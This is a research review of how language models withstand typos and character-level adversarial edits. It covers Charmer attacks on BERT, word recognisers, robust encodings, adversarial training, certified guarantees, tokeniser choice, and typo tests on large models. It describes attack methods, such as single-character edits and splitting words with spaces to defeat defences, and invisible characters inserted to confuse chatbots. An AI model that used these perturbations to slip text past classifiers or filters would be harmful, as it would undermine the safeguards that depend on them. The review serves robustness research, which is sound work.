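Charmer fooled the model with the encoding on only 7 of the 732 sentences it had classified correctly, which fits the guarantee that Jones and colleagues calculated. The limits alone hardly protect BERT, so most of this robustness comes from the encoding.

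With the recogniser correcting its input, BERT's accuracy under Charmer's attack was about 26%, compared with up to 68% under two edits in Pruthi and colleagues' original test. Charmer could make more edits, and it could replace a letter with any other letter, not just its neighbours on the keyboard. In one favourable review, it changed "astounding" to "antounding", which the recogniser turned into "annoying".

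Without the limits, fooling BERT took 1.28 edits on average with the recogniser and 1.47 with no defence. An average of 1.28 means that at least 72% of the attacks on the recogniser needed only one edit. One edit was enough in 64% of the attacks on BERT alone, so an attacker who can make any single edit succeeds more often when the recogniser is used.

### Which limits matter most

Abad Rocamora and colleagues also lifted each limit separately and kept the other four. The table shows the attack success rates, in per cent:

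| Limit lifted | Word recogniser | Robust encoding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.34 | 0.96 |
| Lowercase letters only | 99.22 | 98.09 |
| First letter fixed | 98.58 | 88.93 |
| Last letter fixed | 93.91 | 71.72 |
| One edit per word | 74.09 | 5.46 |
| Short words off limits | 74.61 | 0.96 |

Lifting the limit on short words made no difference to the encoding, which already covered typos in words such as "at". Allowing characters other than lowercase letters, especially spaces, did the most damage. Both defences treat a space as the end of a word, so neither can rejoin a word that an attacker has split. The recogniser turned "ch rming" into "cold running", and the encoding turned "asto nding" into "also nothing".

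Developers could extend the encoding to cover changes to the first letter, but "bear", "wear" and "tear" would then be typos of one another. Giving them all the same code would lower accuracy on clean text, which is already the encoding's main weakness. Changes to spacing are even harder to cover, because the encoding handles each word separately. Fixed rules for removing extra spaces probably would not help much, because the normaliser that Bitton and colleagues built at Meta repaired only a small part of the damage from such spaces.

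### Do the wider edits preserve meaning?

If an edit changes what a sentence means, a different answer from the model may be correct. Abad Rocamora and colleagues argue that in a classification task, an attacker can change the meaning of one word if the sentence as a whole still means the same. They measured similarity in meaning with a program that compares vectors for the original and edited sentences and gives identical ones a score of 1. For attacks on the recogniser, the average score was 0.90 without the limits and 0.85 within them, probably because the attacker needed fewer edits without them. For attacks on the encoding, it was 0.88 without the limits and 0.92 within them.

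An average like this can hide individual failures. One attack on an undefended model changed "not able to be searched" to "Got able to be searched", which removes the negation. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, reports similar problems in attacks on the captions that tell an image generator what to draw. The search turned a "bear" into a "beer" and a "stop sign" into a "shop sign", and the generator correctly drew what the new captions described. For this task, the researchers therefore banned edits that create new English words.

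The older limits would not have prevented changes like "stop" to "shop". This edit obeys all five rules because the words have the same first and last letters and differ by one lowercase letter. "Ch rming" breaks the rules, yet most people would still understand it. The limits are therefore a poor test of whether an edit preserves meaning.

Some of the successful attacks in the retest probably changed the meaning, so 100% may be slightly too high. But most of the attacks on the recogniser needed only one edit, and one edit rarely reverses the opinion in a film review. Spammers can also add spaces and punctuation as easily as change letters. The retest is less informative about accidental typos, because people who make them don't search for the most harmful one.

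### Training on the most harmful single edit

Abad Rocamora and colleagues then used Charmer to train BERT on the most harmful single edit to each sentence, with none of the five limits. For comparison, they trained other copies on replaced words, using an attack called TextGrad. Each method made one pass through SST-2 and was repeated from five random starting points. The table gives the averages, in per cent:

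| Training | Clean accuracy | Success of one-character attacks | Success of word replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.43 | 64.02 | 95.16 |
| Character edits | 87.20 | 20.34 | 95.17 |
| Replaced words | 80.94 | 67.34 | 71.36 |

Training on character edits cut the success of one-character attacks by two-thirds but did nothing against word replacement. Training on replaced words seems to have made the model slightly more vulnerable to character edits. The increase of 3.3 points is smaller than the standard deviation between runs (4.87), so it could be chance. But clean accuracy also fell, so the share of reviews classified correctly under a one-character attack dropped from about 33% to 26%.

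The researchers conclude that adversarial training is a more promising route to character-level robustness than correcting typos. Their main comparison gives adversarial training an advantage, because the recogniser and the encoding faced up to ten edits and the adversarially trained model only one. The average number of edits allows a fairer comparison with the recogniser, because it implies that at least 72% of the attacks on the recogniser needed only one edit. The recogniser's accuracy against a single unrestricted edit was therefore at most 25%, compared with about 69% for the adversarially trained model. This supports the researchers' conclusion for one edit on film reviews, but the retest doesn't show how accurate the trained model is against several.

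### Why earlier experiments found less benefit

Earlier researchers reported anything from almost no gain to a large one. Some of them gave attack success rates and others gave accuracy, which makes the results look more different than they are. This table converts them all to accuracy under attack, in per cent:

| Experiment | Attack in the test | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
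| Pruthi and colleagues, BERT | Best single edit, within limits | 45.8 | 47.0 |
| Pruthi and colleagues, BERT | Two edits, within limits | 24.6 | 20.2 |
| Ebrahimi and colleagues, letter-based model | Search over many substitutions | 1.7 | 28.3 |
| Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, small network | Search for up to three keyboard typos | 36.5 | 74.9 |
| Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, small network | Every choice of up to three keyboard typos | 10.3 | 25.8 |
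| Abad Rocamora and colleagues, BERT | One edit of any kind | 33.3 | 69.5 |

The two rows for Huang, Stanforth and colleagues describe the same models, so the rows differ only in how thoroughly the researchers searched for harmful typos.

Charmer also searches only some of the possible edits, but for single edits it misses very little. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared it with a check of all possible single edits on small letter-based classifiers. The two accuracies differed by less than 0.2 points in all twelve comparisons. BERT could behave differently, but its 69.5% is probably close to the true robust accuracy for one edit.

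The number of edits explains much of the remaining difference. Ebrahimi and colleagues let the attacker change many letters, which is far harder to resist than one edit. But the number of edits does not explain why Pruthi and colleagues gained only about one point, since they also tested BERT against single edits.

Pruthi and colleagues' training was probably too weak. They had 8,544 reviews, while Abad Rocamora and colleagues had about 67,000 training examples and searched for the worst edit to each one. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also trained the model to treat the clean and altered versions alike. This gives the model more information than the sentiment labels, which Pruthi and colleagues had suspected were too weak a signal.

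*Robustness in Both Domains* separates the effect of stronger examples from these other differences. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used CLIP, a model that represents images and text as vectors in the same space, so that a caption ends up close to a matching picture. They trained its text half to give an altered caption nearly the same vector as the original. They used 80,000 captions, with 30 passes over them in the main experiments, and varied only how many random edits they tried before choosing the most harmful one.

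They then tested the models on classifying news by topic, with one edit per text. Accuracy under attack was 44.5% before this training, 54.4% after training on random edits, and 63.2% after training on edits chosen from a much larger sample. The stronger examples helped more, but random edits gave about half of the gain. Pruthi and colleagues had found that random edits did not help at all. The results probably differ because CLIP was trained on far more altered text and had to reproduce a whole vector instead of one label.

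A less thorough search can produce training examples that work nearly as well. In a shorter experiment with a smaller CLIP model, training with Charmer gave 60.2% accuracy under attack, and training with the sampling method gave 59.8%. Charmer took 118 seconds to attack a batch of 128 captions, while sampling took about 3 seconds.

Training on single edits also gave some protection against two edits. In a test of finding the right picture for a caption, two edits lowered the original CLIP's success rate from 49.1% to 30.7%. The success rate of a version with robust text and image encoders fell less, from 48.7% to 40.2%.

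Adversarial training that makes a model ignore more typos can also make it lose differences between real words, a problem Jones and colleagues faced when different words shared a typo. If an edit turns "bear" into "beer", the training teaches CLIP to give both words similar vectors. Training with such edits lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 74.7% to 65.5%. Banning edits that create new words kept that accuracy at 72.6%, but lowered accuracy on attacked news from 66.3% to 63.2%.

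### Guarantees for any small number of edits

Some researchers let an attacker change any letters and limit only the number of edits. The *Levenshtein distance* between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. "Hello" is at distance 1 from "Helo" and distance 2 from "Haloo".

This covers many more typos than the earlier guarantees did. With substitutions of neighbouring keys only, a sentence in SST-2 has at most 206 versions at distance 1. With any edit anywhere, it has up to 33,742. Abad Rocamora and colleagues avoid checking them all by calculating how much one edit can change the classifier's output. The table compares accuracy under a Charmer attack with *verified accuracy*, the share of texts for which the calculation proves that the correct answer cannot change. The true robust accuracy lies between the two. All figures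 are percentages, for the version of the classifier with the highest verified accuracy at one edit:

| Texts | Clean | Attack, one edit | Verified, one edit | Attack, two edits | Verified, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 74.80 | 62.20 | 38.80 | 46.47 | 13.93 |
| Film reviews, sentences (SST-2) | 69.69 | 45.26 | 18.69 | 26.11 | 1.83 |
| Film reviews, full length (IMDb) | 74.57 | 67.43 | 31.37 | 59.77 | 5.90 |
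| Fake news | 98.00 | 92.00 | 91.33 | 79.33 | 75.33 |

Only the fake-news result looks strong enough to be useful, and it comes from 50 articles. For the other texts, the guarantee almost disappears by the second edit. Longer texts within a collection are easier to verify, presumably because each character makes up less of the evidence.

The guarantee also lowers clean accuracy. On film reviews held back from training, an ordinary version of the same small network reached 87.2%, but the method could not verify any of its answers. A version built to limit the effect of each edit reached 66.6%, with a verified accuracy of 7.2%. The adversarially trained BERT did better than that under attack, though it has no guarantee.

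The deletion method of Huang and colleagues, which takes a vote over copies of a text with most words missing, works with a large pretrained model but counts edits in whole words. Let $p$ be the chance of deleting a word, $\mu_1$ a lower limit on the share of copies that get the most common label, and $\mu_2$ an upper limit on the share for the runner-up. The prediction is safe against

$$r=\left\lfloor\log_p\left(1-\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{2}\right)\right\rfloor$$

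changed, added or deleted words. With $p=0.9$ and complete agreement between the copies, $r$ is 6. If the leading label is only 60 percentage points ahead, $r$ falls to 3.

This method's guarantee can cover the split words that the recogniser failed on. Writing "ch rming" for "charming" counts as two edits, one replaced word and one added word. But for half of the full-length film reviews, the guarantee covered two edits or fewer, so one split word could reach or exceed that limit.

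*AdaptDel* deletes a larger share of the words from longer texts, which tolerate deletion better. It reports guarantees that cover up to $10^{30}$ times as many altered versions of a typical text. Each additional word edit multiplies the number of versions by a million or more, so a factor of $10^{30}$ amounts to only about five more edited words.

### Input correction since the retest

Researchers who work on input correction do not seem to have answered the retest directly. *BERT-Defense*, an earlier paper by Keller and colleagues, offers a possible reply. It describes a corrector that needs no training of its own. The corrector guesses each word from its letters and BERT's predictions from the context, then repeats the process to refine the guess. On a benchmark that included missing spaces, it did about as well as crowd workers who had seen three examples. The 2024 retest did not include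 it, so nobody knows how it would do against an attacker who searches for its mistakes.

The problem persists in larger language models too. In 2026, Zhu and colleagues tested several ways to repair prompts for Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters. They put random typos in one word in ten, without searching for harmful ones.

A spell-checker recovered 30% of the accuracy lost to keyboard typos on questions about a passage, and 13% on arithmetic problems. It made the results worse on both tasks when the typos were swapped letters. These differences are small, since each test had 100 questions and 30% of the loss is three questions. Asking the model to repair its own prompt recovered half of the loss from keyboard typos in arithmetic, but cut accuracy on the passage questions from 73% to 13%, because the model rewrote parts of the passage that it needed for the answer. Using a model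 with 70 billion parameters as the rewriter recovered the whole loss from keyboard typos in the passage questions, but none of the loss in the other three tests.

Zhu and colleagues also built a system that looks for damaged words and changes only those. It found most of them but also changed many correct words, and it brought no significant gain in any of eight tests. Some typos can't be detected because the result is also valid text. If a typo turns 14 into 41, for example, no corrector, robust encoding or adversarial training could recover the number the writer meant.

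For typos that leave a trace, Zhu and colleagues recommend building robustness into training or into the way a model represents text, rather than correcting the prompt afterwards. Their advice on correction is consistent with the 2024 retest, but they are more optimistic about encodings. The retest showed that one encoding fails on typos it wasn't designed for, which doesn't rule out a representation based on units smaller than words.

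## How the choice of tokeniser affects robustness to noise

A model that reads smaller units of text might not need training on noise. The smallest practical unit is the byte, the eight-bit number computers use to store text. An English letter takes one byte, while accented letters and characters in most other scripts take two or more.

The old spelling "capitall" adds only one byte to "capital", but the two spellings may have no tokens in common, since most of the tokenisers that Altıntaş and colleagues examined split "capitall" into "capit" and "all".

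However, small tokens don't make a model robust by themselves. Belinkov and Bisk's character-level translation system broke down on misspelled text, and so did the character-level classifier that HotFlip attacked. Both were small models trained on little text, and recent experiments test whether small tokens help larger models.

### Fourteen models that differ only in their tokeniser

Existing language models differ in size, training text, design and tokeniser, so comparing them can't isolate the tokeniser's effect. For *TokSuite*, Altıntaş and colleagues therefore trained 14 models from scratch, each with the tokeniser of a well-known system. All the models had the same design, about a billion parameters excluding token vectors, and the same training budget of about 100 billion tokens in five languages. If two tokenisers shared a token, both models started with the same random vector for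 it.

The test consists of easy multiple-choice questions, such as "The capital of France is", which native speakers altered in realistic ways. The score is the share of a model's accuracy that the alteration removes:

$$\text{loss}=\frac{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{altered}}}{A_{\text{clean}}}$$

These are the losses for some of the tokenisers, in per cent. The first four columns are for English, and the last covers all languages and kinds of change, including decorative fonts and mathematical notation:

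| Tokeniser | Typos | Keyboard slips | Missing letters | Changed inflections | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 8 | 22 | 4 | 2 | 17 |
| ByT5 (bytes) | 17 | 19 | 9 | 21 | 22 |
| Comma | 20 | 5 | 10 | 2 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 24 | 13 | 18 | 7 | 24 |
| Llama 3.2 | 8 | 12 | 17 | 14 | 26 |
| Average of all 14 | 15 | 18 | 13 | 12 | 24 |

The byte-level tokeniser comes from ByT5, a Google model published in 2022. It did better than average on missing letters but slightly worse on typos and keyboard slips, and much worse on inflections. The byte sequences for "return" and "returned" share six letters, but unlike base-inflection encoding, they don't mark the two words as forms of one verb. Altıntaş and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which ByT5 needed more layers than a subword model of the same design to capture word structure.

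The individual columns are not very reliable. The English part of the benchmark has 1,180 examples, or about 28 for each of 42 kinds of change, so ByT5's deficit amounts to less than one question on typos and two or three on inflections. The rankings also vary with the kind of noise, with Comma doing best on keyboard slips but badly on typos. The evidence for byte-level tokenisation is better outside English. The ByT5 tokeniser lost 13% of its accuracy on keyboard slips in Turkish, compared with an average of 24%, and it tied for the smallest loss from noise across the four other languages.

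TokenMonster, which has only 32,000 tokens and learned them from English text, did best overall. Many tokenisers have separate tokens for "hello" with and without a space in front, but TokenMonster treats them alike. It also looks ahead before deciding where to split the text. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect this consistency explains its robustness, although real tokenisers differ in too many ways to be sure.

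A small loss can also come from a low starting point. TokenMonster's model had the lowest clean accuracy of the 14, at 76% on average. On English questions, noise reduced its accuracy from 88% to about 79%, a relative loss of 10%. The model with the Llama tokeniser had a larger relative loss, 15%, but it fell from 100% to 85% and so was still more accurate on the noisy questions.

Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that the tokeniser matters more for robustness than the size of the model, and their results support this for most kinds of change, but not for typing noise. With the Llama tokeniser, a model with 300 million parameters lost 20% of its accuracy on noisy English text, one with a billion lost 15%, and one with 7 billion lost 9%. Among models of the same size, the loss ranged from 10% to 19% depending on the tokeniser, so a larger model helped about as much as a better tokeniser.

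A model can also become less sensitive to unusual splits during training. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, gave a 7-billion-parameter model the same text split into different valid tokens and measured how much its internal vectors changed. Although the model was not trained to treat the splits alike, the choice of split affected its early and middle layers less as training went on, while the effect on the last layer grew.

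### How much a typo changes the tokens

In their August 2026 study, Tao, Friedland and Kong measured how much noise changes the token sequence. They counted the fewest token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the clean sequence into the noisy one, and divided by the length of the clean sequence. Replacing 10% of the characters gave between 0.66 and 0.86, depending on the tokeniser, while deleting 10% of the words gave about 0.1. Character noise therefore disturbed the tokens 6 to 10 times as much as word deletion.

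Part of that ratio comes from how Tao and colleagues matched the two kinds of noise. If each character has a 10% chance of changing, a five-letter word has a 41% chance of containing an error, so character noise damages about four times as many words as deletion removes. The gap per edit is smaller. Changing one character altered 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, two to three times as many as the 1.0 to 1.7 altered by deleting a whole word.

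The damage depends on the kind of noise as well as on how much it disturbs the tokens. When both kinds disturbed the tokens equally, deleting a word moved the model's representation of the sentence about three times as far as changing characters did. A misspelled word still carries some of its meaning.

If splitting is what makes typos harmful, a model that reads single characters should be less affected by them. Tao and colleagues tested this with CANINE, an earlier Google model of that kind, and three subword models, BERT and two of its relatives. They trained all four in the same way to give similar sentences similar vectors, then compared the models' similarity scores with human judgements. With 10% of the characters replaced, CANINE kept 70% of its clean score, while the subword models kept 49% to 55%. With words deleted, all four kept 85% to 90%. CANINE's advantage appeared only with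 character noise, which is good evidence that splitting is the cause, although CANINE also differs from the other models in its original training.

In a separate experiment in the same study, Tao and colleagues replaced half of BERT's training pairs with pairs made up of a clean sentence and its misspelled version. This raised the share of the score that BERT kept from 52% to 59%, but slightly lowered its score on clean text. CANINE kept 70% without any noise in this training, so a rough comparison suggests that changing the units can help more than adding typos to the training set. But CANINE still lost 30% of its score, and Tao and colleagues did not search for the typos that would hurt it most. They also did not try training CANINE on noise, which might have helped further.

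### Can a model learn to handle typos without seeing any?

Belinkov and Bisk found that training on one kind of noise barely helped with other kinds. Tao and colleagues report a result that seems to contradict this. They trained existing language models a little further on noisy text, updating only the upper layers, and measured how much the models' next-token predictions changed when the prompt contained noise.

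Their measure is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. Let $P$ be the model's probabilities for the next token after the clean prompt, $Q$ its probabilities after the noisy one, and $M$ the average of the two. Then

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_t P(t)\log\frac{P(t)}{M(t)}+\frac12\sum_t Q(t)\log\frac{Q(t)}{M(t)}$$

The divergence is 0 if the two predictions are identical and about 0.69 if they have no token in common. If the model assigns all its probability to "Paris" after the clean prompt but splits it evenly between "Paris" and "the" after the noisy one, the divergence is 0.22.

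With 10% of the characters replaced, the average divergence was 0.30 before the extra training. It fell to 0.17 after training on either character noise or text with deleted words. The predictions of the models trained on deleted words became just as stable under misspelling, even though this training included no misspellings.

This may mean that the rule from translation is too strict for large language models, and that training on almost any noise teaches them to rely less on each token. But the comparison lacks a model trained for equally long on clean text, so some or all of the gain could come from the extra training. The two averages also cover different sets of models, nine for character noise and six for deleted words.

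Stable predictions can also be wrong, which is a more serious problem. In another of Tao and colleagues' experiments, further training improved the noise measure while the model's task accuracy fell to nearly zero. A model that can no longer do a task may give the same useless answer to clean and noisy prompts. Tao and colleagues don't report task accuracy for the models trained on deleted words, so their results don't show that these models answer misspelled questions any better.

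Training the study's sentence-vector models on character noise helped only against character noise, which is closer to what Belinkov and Bisk would have expected. For now, it still seems safer for a developer choosing training data to assume that training on one kind of noise protects only against that kind.

Tao and colleagues did report task accuracy for models trained and tested on character noise. Each pair of figures gives accuracy in per cent after ordinary fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on partly noisy text:

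| Model and task | Clean | 10% of characters replaced | 30% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, news topics | 67 / 68 | 67 / 69 | 46 / 59 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, film reviews | 90 / 87 | 79 / 77 | 57 / 62 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, news topics | 76 / 72 | 76 / 73 | 61 / 66 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, film reviews | 91 / 91 | 83 / 88 | 55 / 74 |

Clean accuracy fell by 3 or 4 points in two of the four cases, although the paper describes it as preserved. The gains from noisy training are large only when 30% of the characters are wrong. At that rate, more than 80% of five-letter words contain an error, and few people make that many typing mistakes. At 10%, noisy training helped in two cases and hurt in the other two.

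### What it costs to read bytes

ByT5 showed that a byte-level model could match subword models on many tasks. Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, also credits it with finding that byte-level models tolerate noise and unusual spellings better. The drawback is that byte sequences are longer. Videau, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2025), in *From Bytes to Ideas*, found that their mostly English training text contained 4.56 times as many bytes as Llama 3 tokens, so a standard Transformer would need 4.56 times as many steps to read it byte by byte. Attention, which compares every position with the earlier ones, would need about 21 times as many comparisons if the model read the whole text at once.

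Because the ByT5 tokeniser uses more tokens for the same text, the *TokSuite* results are also harder to interpret. Altıntaş and colleagues trained every model on the same number of tokens, so the model with the ByT5 tokeniser was trained on 100 gigabytes of text and the one with the Llama tokeniser on 452. This difference may explain some of the ByT5-tokeniser model's lower clean accuracy (80% against 87%) and its trouble with inflections. When they retrained four of the models on equal amounts of text, robustness hardly changed, but the model with the ByT5 tokeniser was not among the four.

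Newer byte-level models shorten the sequence inside the network. Videau and colleagues' AU-Net processes bytes in its first layers, then keeps one vector per word for the next layers. Deeper versions then keep one vector for every two words, and later one for every four. Most of the computation happens on these shorter sequences, so training takes about as much compute as it does for a subword model.

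The two-level version scored 69.9 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short texts, while a subword model using roughly the same computation scored 70.2. The four-level version scored 73.7 with about a quarter more computation. Byte-level models did worse than subword models on a trivia test, but the gap seemed to disappear with larger models or more training text.

Such a model has to be pretrained from scratch, and developers can't simply reuse their old settings. Videau and colleagues had to work out new formulas for the learning rate and the number of examples per update. Their method also finds word boundaries by looking for spaces, so it doesn't suit languages written without them. Relying on spaces may be a weakness in English too, because writing "ch rming" for "charming" would make the network form two word vectors instead of one. In *TokSuite*, the byte-level model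 lost 69% of its accuracy when spaces were put between letters, slightly more than the average of 64%.

Videau and colleagues chose special tests that cover spelling puzzles and translation between less common languages. These tests provide little evidence about robustness to noise, because a model that can manipulate letters may still misread a typo. Most of the evidence that byte-level models are robust therefore comes from older designs such as ByT5 and CANINE.

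### Building the vectors from letters

Shravan keeps the ordinary tokeniser, so sequences stay short, and changes only how the model gets each token's vector. *Kronecker embeddings* calculate it from the token's bytes instead of looking it up in a learned table.

Imagine a grid with a row for each of the 256 possible bytes and a column for each position in a token. The token "run" fills three cells: "r" in column 1, "u" in column 2 and "n" in column 3. This pattern is fixed, and the model learns one matrix that turns any such pattern into a vector. If two tokens have lengths $L_1$ and $L_2$ and share $m$ filled cells, the similarity of their patterns is

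$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{L_1L_2}}$$

"Separate" and "seperate" have the same letter in seven of eight positions, so an encoding based on letters and their positions gives the two words a similarity of 0.88. In an ordinary embedding table, nothing makes their vectors similar unless the misspelling was common in the training text.

The method handles added and missing letters badly because they move every later letter to a different column. "Sparate", with the second letter missing, shares only its first cell with "separate", so their similarity is 0.13. Belinkov and Bisk found that missing letters are common in real misspellings. Conversely, "compute" and "commute" have a similarity of 0.86 although their meanings are unrelated. Unlike words that share a code in Jones and colleagues' encoding, they still have different vectors, so the later layers can use context to distinguish them.

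The tokeniser also limits the benefit. If it splits a misspelled word into pieces, each piece gets its own pattern, with positions counted from the start of that piece. The similarity of 0.88 applies only if both spellings are single tokens.

Shravan trained two small models of 124 million parameters, one with Kronecker embeddings and one without, then gave both 110 pairs of prompts, one clean and one with a typo. The model with Kronecker embeddings predicted the same next token for both prompts in 61 pairs (55.5%), compared with 52 (47.3%) for the ordinary model. This is a modest gain from a single training run of each model, and the typo still changed the Kronecker model's prediction in almost half of the pairs.

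This test also rewards stable predictions rather than correct ones. After "Practice makes", the ordinary model predicted "perfect" when the prompt was clean and "a" when it had a typo. The model with Kronecker embeddings predicted "it" both times, which counted as a success. The ordinary model was slightly better at recalling facts.

Across three training runs, the new embeddings lowered the model's error in predicting held-out text by 2.5%, while each training step took 1.2% longer. The comparison slightly favours the new method, because its model had a separate table for predicting tokens and 3.1 million more trainable parameters, while the ordinary model used one table for both reading and predicting. The method would save parameters in very large models, for example by replacing 537 million on the input side with 34 million in a design with 120 billion parameters. But it needs a new pretraining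 run, and Shravan did not compare it with a byte-level model or with training on typos.

### Changing the tokens of an existing model

Most developers start from a model that someone else has trained, so they can't use a method that needs new pretraining. They can instead use a subword model's token probabilities to calculate what it would predict byte by byte. Altıntaş and colleagues tried this with their model that uses the Gemma 2 tokeniser. Its accuracy on clean text fell from 86% to 65%, so it probably answered fewer altered questions correctly than before, even though its average accuracy loss from altered text fell from 26% to 17%. Its loss from English noise stayed at 16%, and a test of 40 examples took hours instead of minutes.

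*LiteToken* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes a much smaller change. Tokenisers build long tokens by joining shorter ones, and some of the intermediate pieces stay in the vocabulary although ordinary text hardly ever uses them. Once "include" and "including" have their own tokens, "includ" appears mostly in misspellings and other odd text, so the model gets little training on it. These rarely used pieces made up 4% to 10% of the English tokens in six widely used tokenisers.

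LiteToken removes these tokens, splits any word that used them and rejoins the parts using the tokens that remain. "Corruptions", which one tokeniser split into "cor" and "ruptions", becomes "corruption" and "s". Sun and colleagues report better robustness to misspelled text without further training. The method can help only when a typo would have produced one of the removed tokens, because any other misspelling is tokenised as before.

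## Typing errors and non-standard grammar in large language models

Researchers designed most of the defences described so far for small models that perform a single task. General-purpose language models now do many of the same tasks, and their training text contains plenty of misspellings, so a developer might hope to need no defence at all. In August 2026, Zhu and colleagues published results suggesting that this hope is premature. With keyboard slips or swapped letters in one word in ten, they tested models on questions about a passage, questions about practical common sense, a test of choosing sentence endings, and school arithmetic. The table gives average accuracy in per cent:

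| Model | Clean | Keyboard slips | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, answering directly | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning first | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 79.8 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion parameters | 86.9 | 73.2 | 70.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 69.6 | 55.0 | 53.9 |

GPT-5.4 lost 5 to 9 points when it answered directly and 9 to 15 when it wrote out its reasoning first. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning amplifies the damage, but that may be too general. Most of the difference on keyboard slips comes from the task of choosing sentence endings, where the model lost 23 points with reasoning and 6 without. On practical common sense, it lost less with reasoning (8 points) than without (16). Each of these figures is based on 100 questions.

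In arithmetic, altered numbers did the most harm. Of the problems that four open models had solved, they got 77% wrong when a swap changed a number and 33% wrong when it didn't. This may be why swapped letters lowered GPT-5.4's arithmetic score by 15 points when it answered directly, while keyboard slips lowered it by only 4. In another test, Zhu and colleagues put typos either in the relevant part of a problem or in an irrelevant sentence of the same length. The open models' scores fell by 21 points in the first case and 2.5 in the second.

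### Noise after every letter

Some models can read text that looks far worse than this. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, wanted to discourage students from pasting exam questions into chatbots. They inserted one, two or three invisible characters after every visible one, so that a student sees a normal question but the chatbot receives text that is at least half noise. These are the October 2025 results on school arithmetic, in per cent:

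| Model | Clean | One per character | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4 | 88.5 | 80.0 | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3 | 82.2 | 61.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning | 96.4 | 79.8 | 52.2 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning | 95.6 | 57.5 | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6 | 10.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The invisible characters split every word into single letters and also put noise between them. To separate the two effects, Zhuo and colleagues gave the models clean text with one token per character. Llama 3.1 70B still scored 88.3%, and Qwen3 32B fell only from 95.6% to 93.0%, so the noise causes most of the harm in large models.

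Zhuo and colleagues first guessed that a model detects the pattern, copies out the real letters one by one, and then solves the clean problem. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3 30B wrote out a cleaned problem in 67% of its answers. About half of those answers were correct, compared with a third of the others. An instruction to remove the noise first raised the model's accuracy from 43.4% to 66.0%, and a worked example raised it to 78.8%.

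But the model wrote whole words rather than single letters, and its accuracy fell to 5.2% when a long, irrelevant introduction with the same noise came before the problem. A rule for skipping every other character would work equally well on long texts. Zhuo and colleagues therefore think the model filters out much of the noise internally before it writes anything. They found parts of the network that attend mainly to the real characters, but they present internal filtering as a hypothesis.

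Invisible characters add heavy but regular noise, and they leave every original letter in place and in order. A typo can remove or replace the one letter that identifies a word, so a model that handles invisible characters may still misinterpret an ordinary misspelling.

### Human-like typos in twelve languages

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, October 2025) describes MulTypo, a program designed to imitate the errors people make on a keyboard. It puts errors more often in longer words and near the middle or end of a word. It replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key on the keyboard for the text's language, adds or drops a letter, or swaps two letters that a touch typist would type with different hands. It leaves numbers alone, so the original answer to an arithmetic problem stays correct.

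At least 15 people per language judged whether the typos looked natural. In English, they accepted an average of 10 of 15 sentences with MulTypo's typos, compared with 4.8 of 15 with typos that ignored the keyboard layout. MulTypo also did better in the other languages except Arabic, where the difference was not significant.

Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. The models were most robust at deciding how two sentences are related, and Qwen3's scores on this task hardly changed when 10% of the words had typos. Arithmetic scores fell much more, from about 48% to 33% for the Gemma models when 40% of the words had typos. Adding more solved examples to the prompt raised scores but did not narrow the gap between clean and misspelled text.

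Accuracy depended heavily on how the typos were generated. With 40% of words altered, Gemma 3 4B solved 42.7% of arithmetic problems with MulTypo's errors, 36.2% with errors from Wikipedia's edit history and 26.0% with random typos that ignored keyboard layout. The paper describes MulTypo as falling between the other two in difficulty, but in its own results, scores were higher with MulTypo than with either of them in 12 of 15 comparisons. MulTypo's errors may therefore be slightly too easy, while tests with purely random typos probably exaggerate the harm to ordinary users.

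Language mattered as well. The table gives the share of its average score that each family lost with typos in 10% of the words, in per cent:

| Language | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.0 (a gain) | 5.6 | 3.0 |
| German | 1.5 | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| Russian | 11.9 | 4.7 | 15.8 |
| Hindi | 9.4 | 10.0 | 8.6 |
| Bengali | 10.6 | 17.5 | 5.9 |

A service tested only in English could therefore look robust and still fail many of its users. The comparison is rough because not every benchmark exists in every language.

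The evidence on model size is mixed. The smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% of its score and the largest 3.7%, but the smallest and largest Qwen3 models both lost 5.7%. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* found in February 2025 that larger models kept more of their accuracy, while *LANTERN* (2026) found no reliable link with size. Accuracy on clean text is also a poor predictor of robustness. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared 41 models on recognising what a user wants. Qwen2 7B was the most accurate on clean requests, but it lost nearly nine times as many points to typos as Qwen2.5 7B did.

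### One keystroke in Korean

Korean writing groups its letters, called *jamo*, into blocks of one syllable each. The word for a cold, 감기 (*gamgi*), has two blocks, and the first contains ㄱ (*g*), ㅏ (*a*) and ㅁ (*m*). A typist presses one key per letter, and the computer assembles the blocks.

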